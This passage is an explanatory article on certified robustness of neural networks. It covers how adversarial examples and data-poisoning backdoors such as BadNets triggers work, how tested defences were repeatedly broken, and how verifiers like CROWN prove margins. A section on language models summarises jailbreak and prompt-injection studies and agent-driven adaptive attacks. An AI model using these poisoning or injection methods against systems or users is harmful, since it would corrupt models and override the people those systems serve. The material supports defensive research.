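# Certified robustness against adversarial examples and backdoor attacks

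## How do adversarial examples and backdoor attacks differ?

A machine-learning model has certified robustness when a mathematical proof, the certificate, shows that no attack of a stated kind can change its prediction. Adversarial examples are inputs that an attacker alters slightly after training so that the model misclassifies them. Researchers developed certificates against them because new attacks kept breaking defences that had passed tests but had no proof. A backdoor attacker acts earlier, planting a behaviour in the model before deployment, often by corrupting the training data, and later activates it with a particular pattern, the trigger. Both attacks end with an altered input and a wrong prediction, but whether the same proofs can cover both depends on what each attacker controls.

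### Classifiers, margins and norm balls

An image classifier is a function that takes the brightness values of an image's pixels and outputs a score for each class. The class with the highest score is the predicted label. The classifier computes the scores through layers of simple arithmetic with many adjustable numbers, called weights. A training algorithm sets the weights using a training set of correctly labeled pictures. It repeatedly makes small changes to the weights to reduce the loss, a number that measures how far the model's outputs are from the labels. Developers then check the model's accuracy on pictures they held back from training.

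A margin is the score of the correct class minus the score of a rival class. If a photograph of a stop sign scores 7 for "stop sign", 4 for "speed limit" and 1 for "warning", its margins are 3 and 6. The prediction is correct as long as every margin is positive, so an attacker needs to push only one below zero to cause an error.

The attacker must be limited, because anyone who can replace the whole picture can get any label. The usual limit is a norm ball of radius ε, the set of all changes whose size, measured by some norm, is at most ε. A common choice is the max norm, which is the largest change to any single pixel. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) justifies this choice by noting that pictures stored with 8 bits per pixel lose any detail below 1/255 of the brightness range, so a classifier should not react to changes smaller than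 that. The other common choice is the Euclidean norm, the square root of the sum of squared changes over all pixels. Both balls only roughly capture what looks the same to a person. For example, shifting a photograph two pixels to the left makes no difference that matters to a viewer, but it can put the picture far outside a small ball.

A certificate for one picture proves that every margin stays positive across the whole ball of perturbations of size at most ε. Trying out perturbations cannot establish this, because there are too many. In a handwritten digit of 28 by 28 pixels, moving each of the 784 pixels up or down by exactly ε already gives about 10²³⁶ different pictures. A defence that rests on such trials against known attacks is called an empirical defence. To get a certificate, a verifier (the program that searches for the proof) computes a lower bound on the margins that holds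 across the entire ball. A bound above zero completes the proof. Certified accuracy is the share of test pictures that the model classifies correctly and for which such a proof exists.

A verifier is sound if it never certifies a false claim, and complete if it can settle every claim given enough time. Soundness is essential, but completeness can take a lot of computation. *Towards Robustness Certification Against Universal Perturbations* (Zeng, Shi and colleagues, 2023) notes that exact verification is NP-hard even for a single picture and a small network, which means that no known algorithm solves every instance in polynomial time. Most recent verifiers therefore compute a lower bound on the margin that is quick to obtain but somewhat too low. When that bound falls below zero, the true margin may still be positive, and the verifier has produced neither a proof nor an attack. The trigger-search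 tool in *Verifying Neural Networks Against Backdoor Attacks* (Pham and Sun, 2022) therefore returns SAFE, UNSAFE or UNKNOWN. Branch-and-bound search can reduce the number of UNKNOWN results by splitting the problem into cases, bounding each one separately, and splitting again wherever the bound is too loose.

### One photograph, one perturbation

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term "adversarial example" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. Their attack takes a photograph and a wrong label, and searches for the smallest change, in the Euclidean norm, that makes the network output that label. They tested it on pictures that AlexNet, an early deep network for photographs, classified correctly. The altered pictures were hard to tell from the originals by eye, but AlexNet labelled them all "ostrich". The search ran separately for each photograph, so each had its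 own perturbation.

The direction of the change matters much more than its size. On handwritten digits, the same researchers reduced a network's accuracy to zero with perturbations whose standard deviation was about 0.06, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 left the digits hardly readable, but the network still classified 51% of them correctly.

Goodfellow and colleagues explain this with a simple calculation. Suppose that a score is a weighted sum of n pixel values, and that the weights have an average magnitude of m. An attacker who may change each pixel by ε raises the pixels with positive weights and lowers those with negative weights, which increases the score by ε × m × n. No pixel changes by more than ε, but the effect on the score grows with the number of pixels, and a photograph has many thousands. Deep networks are not weighted sums, but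 Goodfellow and colleagues argue that they behave enough like them for a similar attack to work. The attacker computes the gradient of the loss, which gives the direction to move each pixel to increase the loss, and moves every pixel by ε in that direction. This takes only one backward pass through the network. Their demonstration used GoogLeNet, another photograph classifier, with ε = 0.007, about the smallest step that an 8-bit picture can record. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reprints the example, in which the network classifies a panda as a gibbon after the change.

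### One patch for every picture

The standard backdoor design comes from *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), which considers a user who cannot afford to train a network and pays an outside trainer to do it. The user measures the returned network's accuracy on pictures the trainer has never seen and accepts the network if the accuracy is high enough. A malicious trainer therefore needs weights that pass this check and also produce a chosen error whenever the trigger is present.

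Data poisoning, which means altering, adding or removing training examples to change what a model learns, achieves both. In the digit experiments, the trigger was a single bright pixel or a small pattern of bright pixels in the bottom right corner, which is always dark in the original pictures. Gu and colleagues copied a random share of the training pictures, stamped the trigger on the copies, changed their labels to the target label and added them to the training set. They then trained the network without changing its design. Training reduces the loss on all the examples, and the easiest way to fit the stamped ones is to learn that the trigger overrides everything else. Some of the filters in the first layer ended up dedicated to the trigger.

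The single-pixel attack was repeated for all 90 combinations of a true digit and a false one. Error on clean digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points over an honestly trained network, and in some cases it fell slightly. On stamped digits, the network failed to assign the attacker's label at most 0.09% of the time. The attack still worked when stamped pictures made up only 10% of the training set. Researchers summarise such results with benign accuracy, which is all a user can measure by testing on clean pictures, and attack success rate, which is the share of triggered inputs that receive the target label.

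In the road-sign version of the attack, the trigger was a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note. The poisoned network classified more than 90% of the stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on clean signs was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for a network without the backdoor. Gu and colleagues also photographed a stop sign near their office with a real Post-it note on it, and the poisoned network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

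An attacker can poison training data without running the training. Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*, describe outsiders who post corrupted images online for a web scraper to collect, or who submit them directly to whoever compiles the dataset. These outsiders may not control the labels. Clean-label attacks avoid this problem by altering only images that already belong to the target class, so that no label looks wrong, but they tend to succeed less often for the same effort.

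### The two attackers compared

| | Adversarial example | Backdoor (BadNets design) |
|---|---|---|
| When the attacker acts | After training | Before or during training, and again at test time to present the trigger |
| Control of the test input | Yes, within the size limit | Yes, to add the trigger |
| Control of training data | None | A share of the examples |
| Control of labels | None | Yes, for the poisoned examples; none in clean-label attacks |
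| Control of weights | None, though the attacker may know them | Indirect, through the data; direct if the attacker supplies the model |
| Choice of perturbation | Separate for each input, computed against the finished model | One pattern for all inputs, fixed before training |
| Size of perturbation | Small, usually inside a norm ball | Often a few pixels with no limit on how much they change; sometimes a faint pattern over the whole picture |
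| What the defender can inspect | Training data, model and incoming inputs | Everything, if only the data came from outside; the model or merely its outputs, if the model did |

Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, note that backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that need control of both training data and test data. Controlling the test data takes little effort, because the attacker has done the work in advance and only has to add the trigger to an input. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2020) observe in *Backdoor Learning* that someone making adversarial examples, by contrast, has to query the finished model repeatedly or compute its gradients for each new input, which can be too slow for real-time use.

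The size of the change matters a good deal for certificates. A bright pixel in a dark corner of a digit image changes just one value, but by nearly the full brightness range. A max-norm ball large enough to contain that change also contains pictures of all the other digits, and no useful classifier gives one answer throughout such a ball. A limit on the number or position of altered pixels describes a patch much better. However, Li and colleagues report that low-magnitude random noise can also serve as a trigger, and a small norm ball can contain it. A stamped trigger overwrites the pixels beneath it, so the difference between the clean and stamped pictures varies from picture to picture even though the stamp is always the same. Only a trigger that the attacker adds to the pixel values is strictly one fixed perturbation.

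The two weaknesses also have different causes. Gu and colleagues describe adversarial examples as "bugs in non-malicious models", whereas a backdoored network behaves exactly as it was trained to. They expected backdoors to remain possible even if adversarial examples were eliminated, because neural networks are designed to recognise properties of inputs and respond to them differently. Li and colleagues cite some supporting evidence from Weng and co-workers, whose experiments found that adversarial training (training on adversarial examples with their correct labels) sometimes made a model easier to backdoor. The argument is strong against defences that target the cause of adversarial examples, but weaker against proofs about a finished model, because a proof that covers every perturbation in a given set also covers any backdoor triggers in that set.

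### Universal perturbations

One kind of adversarial example closely resembles a trigger. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) looked for a single small perturbation v that would fool a network on most natural pictures. Formally, v must have size at most ξ, and adding it to a randomly drawn picture must change the predicted label with probability at least 1 − δ. Their algorithm goes through a set of sample pictures. Whenever the current v fails to change a picture's label, the algorithm computes the smallest additional perturbation that would do so, adds it to v, and projects the result back into the ball of radius ξ. It repeats the pass through the sample until v fools enough of the pictures.

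The method worked on six image-classification networks, all trained without tampering. A single perturbation for each network changed the labels of between 78% and 94% of the 50,000 validation pictures, none of which were used to compute it. No pixel changed by more than 10 on a scale of roughly 250. Each perturbation was computed from 10,000 pictures, but 500 were enough to fool GoogLeNet on more than 30% of new ones. Perturbations also transferred between networks, and the one computed for VGG-19 changed more than half of the labels on each of the other five.

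A universal perturbation is thus shared across inputs, like a trigger, but found after training, like any other adversarial example. A backdoor attacker picks the pattern first and then makes the network respond to it, so they can choose something inconspicuous or something that still works when the angle and lighting change. An attacker looking for a universal perturbation is limited to patterns that already fool the trained network. In the experiments of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, the wrong labels were also not chosen in advance and fell mostly into a few dominant classes, although later versions of the attack do aim at a chosen class. Some backdoor attackers now combine the two methods by computing a universal perturbation first and then using it as the trigger in poisoned data.

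Zeng and colleagues treat universal perturbations and fixed additive triggers as a single class, shared perturbations. A proof about a finished model holds regardless of where the pattern came from. If no shared perturbation of size ε can lower accuracy below some value, then neither a planted trigger nor a discovered universal perturbation of that size can. Most existing certificates are sample-wise, meaning that they cover attackers who can choose a different perturbation for each input. These certificates remain valid against shared perturbations of the same size, but they can be far too pessimistic because an attacker who must reuse one pattern has fewer options.

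### Triggers that vary, and backdoors without poisoned data

Not every backdoor has a fixed trigger. Li and colleagues trace the first sample-specific attack, in which each picture gets its own pattern, to Nguyen and co-workers. That attack needed control over the training loss as well as the data, but later ones used only poisoned data and hid the pattern with steganography, which conceals a message inside a picture. Other attackers warp the image slightly or move the patch around. In semantic backdoors, the trigger is part of the scene. If every green car in the training set has a wrong label, any green car will set off the backdoor without the attacker altering the test input.

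Pham and Sun leave general input-specific triggers out of their verification method because an ordinary adversarial perturbation is a restricted kind of input-specific trigger. Ruling out all such triggers would therefore require proving ordinary robustness around individual inputs and also ruling out the remaining triggers.

Other backdoors involve no poisoned data. Poisoning is the most studied route, according to *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), but an attacker can also edit the weights of a released model or flip bits in the memory that holds them. In one attack that Li and colleagues describe, flipping 84 of 88 million bits put a backdoor into ResNet-18, a mid-sized image network. *Can Adversarial Weight Perturbations Inject Neural Backdoors?* (2020) considers an attacker who breaks into the server that hosts a model, or uploads a slightly altered copy.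 Rounding often changes the weights slightly when a model moves to different hardware or software, and these changes can hide small malicious edits. Other attackers leave the weights alone and insert a small network that detects the trigger into the model. The training data in all these cases may be clean, so a proof that limits the effect of poisoned examples offers no protection.

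## Why did researchers turn from tested defences to proved ones?

After Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial examples in 2013, researchers began to publish defences, usually with an experiment in which known attacks failed. Other researchers then studied how each defence worked, adapted their attacks to it, and often broke it. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) counts more than thirty peer-reviewed defences broken this way by March 2025.

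### Defensive distillation

*Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015) proposed an early and promising defence called defensive distillation. This method trains one network on labelled pictures, then trains a second to reproduce the class probabilities the first one outputs. Both networks compute these probabilities with the softmax function, which turns scores into positive numbers that add up to one. During training, the scores are divided by a large constant, the temperature, which is reset to 1 afterwards.

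Distillation changed the accuracy of the two networks tested by less than 1.37%. To get a chosen label from the first network, an attacker had to alter at least 14.08% of the input features on average, up from 1.55%. For the second network, the figure rose from 0.39% to 2.57%. The gradients that attackers follow shrank by factors of up to 10³⁰.

The tiny gradients explained the good results. In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) found that distillation makes the inputs to the softmax very large. If the stop sign's scores are 7, 4 and 1, softmax gives "stop sign" a probability of 95%, and changing a pixel moves that probability a little. If the scores are 700, 400 and 100, the probability of "speed limit" is about 10⁻¹³⁰, which a computer rounds to zero in single precision. The computed gradient can then be zero too, so it gives an attack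 no direction in which to change the pixels. But multiplying every score by 100 does not change which score is highest, so the same altered pictures still fool the network.

Carlini and Wagner attacked networks defended by distillation, using a standard attack with the softmax inputs scaled back down and two other minor changes. It produced the label they wanted on 96.4% of handwritten digits, changing 4.7% of the pixels on average. Their follow-up, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), notes that distillation had been credited with cutting the success rate of attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Their three new attacks succeeded every time, with or without distillation.

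### Obfuscated gradients

Two years later, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) showed in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that the problem was common. They examined nine defences without proofs that had been accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, and left out two that had proofs. The nine papers argued for robustness against an attacker who knows the network's weights. Seven of the nine defences relied on what Athalye and colleagues called obfuscated gradients, meaning that they made the gradient useless for finding adversarial examples without removing the examples themselves. Athalye and colleagues broke six of the seven completely and one partly, while staying within the limits that the original papers had set on the attacker.

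A defence can make gradients useless in several ways. Some defences contain a step like rounding, which has no useful slope. Others transform the picture at random, so a gradient computed for one random draw is misleading for the next. Others run the input through so many repeated computations that the gradient becomes vanishingly small or extremely large. Athalye and colleagues got around all of these with approximations, such as a smooth substitute for the rounding step or an average over many random draws.

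The original tests greatly overestimated how well defences worked on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The attacker could change each pixel by up to 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1. One defence, PixelDefend, used a generative model to clean each picture before classifying it, and its designers reported 46% accuracy under attack. The new attack reduced this to 9%. Accuracy with thermometer encoding, which replaces each pixel value with a row of on/off values, fell from 50% to 0%. Another defence randomly resized and padded pictures from ImageNet, a larger photograph collection. Its designers had measured 32.8% accuracy under their strongest attack and had dismissed a stronger one as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues ran such an attack, and accuracy fell to zero.

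They also listed five warning signs of obfuscated gradients. For example, attacks that ignore the gradient may do better than attacks that use it, or a larger perturbation limit may not help the attacker. They cautioned that the list might miss some cases, but it became common to treat a defence that showed none of the signs as sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) criticise this practice in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, arguing that the list cannot serve as a conclusive test.

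### Adaptive attacks

An adaptive attack is designed for a particular defence by someone who knows how that defence works. Almost no defence papers included one in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues circumvented all thirteen of the recent defences they picked from three leading conferences, although the designers of almost all of them had already tested them with adaptive attacks. In most cases, accuracy under attack fell to that of a baseline model without the defence.

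Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques to break the thirteen defences. Many designers had reused an attack that broke some earlier defence without adapting it to their own. Others had chosen a poor loss function for the attack. An attack maximises a number that stands in for success. If that number is highest for a picture that the network still classifies correctly, even a perfect search will fail. The defences were chosen to illustrate different ideas, so they are not a random sample, but the researchers reported every defence they had selected, whatever the result.

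All these failures have the same basic cause. Let R be the share of test pictures that a network classifies correctly under every perturbation in the ball, and let R_test be the share that it classifies correctly under the attacks someone has run. R_test cannot be lower than R, but it can be much higher, and the experiment doesn't show by how much. PixelDefend's R_test was 46% when its designers measured it and 9% when Athalye and colleagues did, but its R was the same both times, and at most 9%.

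### Language models

Large language models face two similar threats. In a jailbreak, a user words a request so that the model gives an answer its developer meant to block. In a prompt injection, a third party hides instructions in a web page, email or document that the model reads while working for someone else. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested twelve defences, each meant to stop jailbreaks or prompt injections. Most had reported attack success rates near zero, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. For MetaSecAlign, which trains the model to ignore injected instructions, the success rate rose from 2% with a standard set of attacks to 96% with adaptive ones. The researchers also ran a contest with over 500 participants, who together broke every scenario in a selected subset. The automated search broke 69% of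 the same scenarios.

Nasr and colleagues consider these evaluations worse than those of image defences a decade earlier, because many designers test only against a fixed list of old attack prompts. Image defences can also be tested with a standard attack that follows the gradient, which is reliable and needs little compute. There is no equally good attack for text because words cannot be changed by small amounts, so a failed attack on a language model is weaker evidence of safety.

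Several evaluations in 2026 found the same gap between fixed and adaptive attacks:

- He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, ran seven defences on a small open model. They took the most successful attack on each defence and averaged the success rates, which gave 21.7% for fixed attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. The adaptive attacks ran on only 40 cases, picked because they were vulnerable, against 420 for the fixed attacks, so the real gap may be smaller.
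- *AutoDojo* (2026) includes a filter that blocked every fixed attack on one model but let 28% of adaptive attacks through. Five defences had kept the fixed attack near zero, and the adaptive one regained ground against all of them except Progent, which restricts the actions an AI agent may take.
- *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) covers nine configurations and more than 20,000 attacks. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually leaked secrets. A filter in ordinary program code, which checked each response before the user saw it, leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks.

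Neither Progent nor the output filter depends on the model's judgement. A rule in program code applies however persuasive the injected text is, so these defences are closer to a guarantee than the ones that failed. He and colleagues also propose their own defence, which trains the model to check each action against the user's request. It kept the success rate of each of six adaptive attacks below 10%, but so far only its designers have reported attacking it.

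Research from Google DeepMind shows that measured robustness depends on the attacker. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) set groups of cooperating AI agents to write prompt injections for 100 scenarios. The most robust model they tested, Gemini 4 Argon, resisted in every scenario when the attacking agents ran on weaker Gemini models and had 150 attempts. The same model resisted in 87% of scenarios when the agents ran on Gemini 4 Argon itself, and in 66% when those agents had up to 320 attempts. Google's defences outside the model were switched off, so these figures do not describe the finished product.

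Automated attackers are also new. In 2020 Tramèr and colleagues wrote that adaptive attacks could not be automated. *AutoAdvExBench* tests that claim on 75 implementations of image defences, 51 from published research and 24 written as teaching exercises. The best single agent succeeded against 21% of the research implementations in March 2025, and the later conference version reports 37% for a combination of agents. In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents devised new attack algorithms for language models that outperformed more than thirty existing ones, and the paper proposes these automated attacks as the minimum test for any new defence. A defence that passes today's tests will therefore face cheaper and more capable attackers later.

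| Study | Year | Defences tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner | 2016 | Defensive distillation | Broken on 96.4% of digits |
| Athalye and colleagues | 2018 | 9 for images | 6 broken, 1 partly broken, 2 held |
| Tramèr and colleagues | 2020 | 13 for images | All 13 circumvented |
| Nasr and colleagues | 2025 | 12 for language models | None robust |
| *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses* | 2026 | 9 configurations for language models | Only output filtering in program code held |

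### Backdoor defences

Nasr and colleagues list backdoor defences among the other areas where published defences are regularly broken. Most backdoor defences look for a trace that the familiar kinds of backdoor leave, and attackers have responded by designing backdoors that do not leave it.

Neural Cleanse looks for the trigger itself. For each class, it searches for the smallest patch that makes the network assign that class to pictures of every other class. In a clean network, every class should need a fairly large patch. A BadNets backdoor makes a tiny patch enough for one class, and Neural Cleanse flags that class. This works well if the trigger is small, always the same and effective on every kind of picture, but an attacker can avoid all three conditions. Warped and sample-specific triggers are not small fixed patches, and source-specific backdoors work only on pictures from one class.

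Neural Cleanse also needs access to the network's internals, which the buyer of a sealed model may not have. *DeBackdoor* (Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2025) searches for triggers using only the model's outputs, and covers patches, blended patterns, colour filters and warps. It detected backdoors almost perfectly in the paper's experiments. The defender still has to specify the kinds of trigger to search for, so a search that finds nothing does not rule out other kinds.

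Other defenders look for outliers in the activations, the numbers that a network's inner layers compute. A poisoned stop sign with the label "speed limit" is still a picture of a stop sign, so its activations should differ from those of real speed-limit signs. Activation clustering divides the examples of each class into groups and looks for a suspicious one. Spectral methods find the direction in which the activations of a class vary most, and remove the examples that lie furthest along it. According to *DeBackdoor*, both approaches need the whole training set and assume that the attacker poisoned it. They also assume that poisoned and clean examples have distinguishable activations. An attacker who runs the training can penalise that difference until the two groups overlap, and one who only supplies data can choose poisoned examples whose activations resemble those of clean ones.

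A defender can also try to remove the backdoor by fine-tuning the network, which means training it further on clean data. The usual test is to apply the original trigger afterwards and see whether it still works. In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (March 2026), Abad, Franch and colleagues reported that this test can be misleading. They planted four kinds of backdoor in image networks and measured how the trigger shifted the average activations in an inner layer. They then searched for other perturbations that produced the target label and shifted the activations in the same direction.

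Abad and colleagues applied this search to networks repaired with two published methods, BAN and NAD. On CIFAR-10, where random guessing would give the target label about 10% of the time, the original triggers worked on 8% to 21% of pictures after BAN, but the new perturbations worked on 74% to 87%. After NAD, the figures were 7% to 10% and 63% to 85%. The researchers also fine-tuned networks on pictures that carried the known trigger and the correct label. This removed most of the original triggers' effect, but new perturbations often still worked.

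The finding is strong evidence that a network can remain unsafe after its trigger stops working, but weaker evidence that the original backdoor survived. The search computes a separate perturbation for each picture, as for an ordinary adversarial example, so these perturbations are not triggers in the usual sense. Each pixel could change by up to 32/255, four times the limit in the CIFAR-10 experiments described above. Clean networks have adversarial examples too, so some of these attacks would probably have worked on a network that never had a backdoor. Abad and colleagues show that the original triggers have almost no effect on clean networks, but this does not establish how well the new search would work on them. They leave the search for a single alternative trigger that works on many pictures to future work.

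### The argument for proofs

A certificate approaches R from below. In their survey *SoK* (2020), Li, Xie and Li describe attacks and verification as two ways of estimating the same quantity, one too high and the other too low. If R_cert is the certified accuracy, then

R_cert ≤ R ≤ R_test.

A new attack can lower R_test, but no attack in the stated class, even one not yet invented, can bring accuracy below R_cert.

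A sound verifier would also have avoided the mistakes described above, because it never treats a stalled search for errors as evidence of robustness. Defensive distillation could make an attack fail by multiplying the scores by 100. This also multiplies every margin by 100 but does not change its sign, so the verifier would certify exactly the same pictures as before. If a defence contained a step that the verifier could not analyse, the verifier would issue no certificate rather than a false one.

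The guarantee covers only a mathematically defined class of attacks. Such a class is easy to define for changes to pixels but much harder for language models, because there is no obvious equivalent of a norm ball that contains every persuasive way to phrase an instruction. Proofs also take a lot of computation, and the methods that need less (the subject of the next section) often fail to certify images on which the network is in fact robust.

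### The reply from adversarial training

The best objection to certification is that one empirical defence has lasted. Adversarial training, in the form developed by Madry and co-workers, looks for the network weights θ that solve

minimise over θ: the average over training examples (x, y) of [ the maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of loss(x + δ, y; θ) ].

Here x is a picture, y its correct label and δ a perturbation. At each training step, the algorithm searches the ball for the perturbation that most damages the current network, then adjusts the weights to reduce that damage. The search takes repeated gradient steps and may miss the worst perturbation, so this training does not prove that the network is robust.

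The two defences that held in 2018 were adversarial training and a close relative. Athalye and colleagues measured 47% accuracy for adversarial training under attack on CIFAR-10, at the same perturbation limit of 0.031 at which thermometer encoding fell to 0%, and could not invalidate its designers' claims. Combining it with other defences often made it less robust. Thermometer encoding with adversarial training had a reported accuracy of 80%, but this dropped to 30% under the new attack, well below adversarial training alone. In 2025 Nasr and colleagues still described adversarial training as the only kind of training shown to give meaningful robustness, and only against the kind of attack used in training; training on a fixed collection of attacks does not work.

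Proofs have also shown that some measured robustness is real. Li, Xie and Li report that exact verifiers, which can handle only small models, have certified high robustness for models trained with strong empirical defences.

The measured robustness of adversarially trained networks is often higher than the certified accuracy of certified networks, but the two numbers are not directly comparable. Suppose that attacks fool a network on 35 of 100 pictures and a verifier certifies 40 others. The network's measured robustness is 65% and its certified accuracy is 40%, because nobody has found either an attack or a proof for the remaining 25 pictures. A fair comparison would run the same attacks and the same verifier on both networks. Part of the gap between the networks would probably remain, because a network that is easy to verify has to satisfy the verifier's loose bounds as well as classify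 pictures correctly, which tends to lower its accuracy.

The reply is therefore a good one for image classifiers and small pixel changes. A developer who wants the fewest errors under the attacks known today may reasonably choose adversarial training. But its record became convincing only after years of attacks by outside experts, and a new defence has no such record. Seven of the nine defences in the 2018 study were not robust, though all nine had looked robust in their designers' own tests. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) notes that adversarial training scales poorly to larger models, lowers accuracy on clean inputs and does not carry over to other types of attack. It concludes that no current defence combines scalability, provable guarantees and practical robustness well enough for deployed systems that handle both images and text.

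The reply is much weaker for backdoors. Adversarial training protects against small changes to pictures whose labels are correct, whereas a poisoner can supply wrong labels and use a trigger far outside the ball. None of the backdoor defences above has a comparable record of surviving attacks. An attacker can also run a published detector on the backdoored network before releasing it, and keep changing the backdoor until the detector finds nothing.

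## How can a network be proved robust around one input?

Li and colleagues treat certifying one image as a minimisation problem, in which the verifier finds the lowest margin over each rival class anywhere in the ball around the image. Most verifiers compute only a lower bound on that minimum. Interval bounds take the least computation. Linear relaxation can give tighter bounds, and branch-and-bound tightens them further by splitting the problem into cases.

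### A margin with two units

Each layer of a typical network computes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs and applies a nonlinear function to each sum. This function is usually ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A weighted sum and its ReLU together form a unit, which is active when the sum is positive and inactive when it is negative.

Proving robustness is difficult because of unstable units, whose input is positive for some perturbations in the ball and negative for others. Without them, the network would be a linear function of the pixels throughout the ball, and a short calculation would give its minimum there.

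Suppose that a "picture" is a single number x, that the attacker can set x anywhere between −1 and 1, and that the margin is

m(x) = 0.1 + ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5).

When x is negative, both units output zero and the margin is 0.1. The margin then rises with x until it reaches 0.6 at x = 0.5, and stays there because further increases in the two units cancel out. The true minimum is 0.1, so the prediction is robust. This is easy to see from the formula, but a network with thousands of units needs a mechanical procedure.

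### Interval bounds

The interval method computes a lower and an upper bound on each number in the network, one layer at a time. If the inputs to a layer have midpoints c and can move by at most r in either direction, the weighted sums Wx + b have midpoints Wc + b and can move by at most |W|r, where |W| is the table of weights with the minus signs removed. ReLU turns a range from l to u into a range from max(l, 0) to max(u, 0). The method takes little more computation than running the network on a couple of pictures.

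In the example, ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 1. The input to the second unit lies between −1.5 and 0.5, so its output lies between 0 and 0.5. The lower bound on the margin is therefore 0.1 + 0 − 0.5 = −0.4, which is too low to prove robustness. No single x can produce this margin, because the first unit's output is lowest when x is zero or less and the second's is highest when x = 1. Interval bounds ignore that both units depend on the same pixel, and in a deep network this error grows from layer to layer.

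### Linear relaxation

A linear relaxation keeps track of that dependence by bounding each unit with straight lines instead of fixed numbers. If the input z of an unstable unit ranges from l to u, then

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

for any slope α between 0 and 1. The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU curve, and the lower line passes through the origin. Stable units are already linear over the range and need no approximation.

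CROWN, a widely used method of this kind, works backwards from the margin, which is a weighted sum of the last layer's units. It replaces each unit that has a positive weight with its lower line, and each unit that has a negative weight with its upper line. Both replacements can only reduce the total. The result is linear in the inputs of those units, which are weighted sums of the layer before, so CROWN can repeat the step until only pixels remain:

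m(x) ≥ a₁x₁ + … + aₙxₙ + c.

Over a max-norm ball, the attacker minimizes this expression by shifting every pixel by ε in the direction that lowers it. The minimum is therefore the expression's value at the original picture minus ε(|a₁| + … + |aₙ|). CROWN computes each unit's range, from l to u, by first running the same procedure on the earlier layers.

The second unit in the example has a minus sign, so it needs the upper line. With l = −1.5 and u = 0.5, that line is 0.25(x + 1). The first unit gets the lower line αx, and the bound is

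m(x) ≥ 0.1 + αx − 0.25(x + 1) = −0.15 + (α − 0.25)x.

Its minimum over the range is −0.15 − |α − 0.25|, so the slope α matters a great deal. A slope of 0 gives −0.4, the same as the interval method, and a slope of 1 gives a worse bound of −0.9. The original CROWN sets slopes by a simple rule. Its successor α-CROWN adjusts them by gradient ascent to improve the bound, in small steps like those used in training. Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so the verifier can stop this search at any point and remain sound.

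A slope of 0.25 gives −0.15, the best result any choice of lines can achieve here. Even if a solver uses all the valid lower lines at once, the relaxation allows the second unit to output 0.25 at x = 0, where its real output is zero. Some methods relax several units together to get tighter bounds, but Li and colleagues rank these among the methods that need more computation.

### Splitting on a unit

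A bound of −0.15 leaves the claim undecided. A branch-and-bound verifier first runs the network on the input where the relaxed margin is lowest. If the real margin there is negative, the input is an adversarial example and the search ends. Otherwise the verifier picks an unstable unit and treats "active" and "inactive" as two cases. The unit is exactly linear in each case, so its relaxation error disappears. The verifier bounds both cases, drops any whose bound is positive, and splits the others again.

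Suppose it splits the example on the first unit, at x = 0. For x ≤ 0, the first unit outputs zero. The second unit's input lies between −1.5 and −0.5, so it also outputs zero, and the margin is exactly 0.1. For x ≥ 0, the first unit outputs x. The second unit's input lies between −0.5 and 0.5, which lowers its upper line to 0.5x. The lower bound on the margin becomes 0.1 + x − 0.5x = 0.1 + 0.5x, and its lowest value is 0.1, at x = 0. The margin is at least 0.1 in both cases, which proves the claim.

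Splitting on the first unit also cuts the range of x in two, so the verifier could handle each case by shrinking the range. In a deep network, a condition such as "this fifth-layer unit is active" holds on an irregular part of the ball, where the short formula for the minimum no longer applies. A general-purpose solver can handle such a condition, but slowly.

β-CROWN builds the condition into the bound with a multiplier. If a case requires z ≥ 0, subtracting βz for any β ≥ 0 cannot raise the bound where the condition holds, so the minimum of the new expression over the whole ball is still a valid bound for the case. In the x ≥ 0 half of the example, the bound 0.1 + 0.5x has a minimum of −0.4 over the full range, at x = −1, which is outside this case. Subtracting βx gives 0.1 + (0.5 − β)x, and with β = 0.5 the minimum is 0.1 again. The verifier adjusts the multipliers and the slopes together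 by gradient ascent. This uses the same kind of arithmetic as running a network, so a graphics processor can bound many cases at once.

The verifier α,β-CROWN combines these techniques. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the verifier also adds cutting planes, which are extra linear constraints that tighten the relaxation. For smaller networks, the verifier can also pass the claim to a solver as a mixed-integer program, where each unstable unit has a variable that is 1 if the unit is active and 0 if not.

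### Which unit to split

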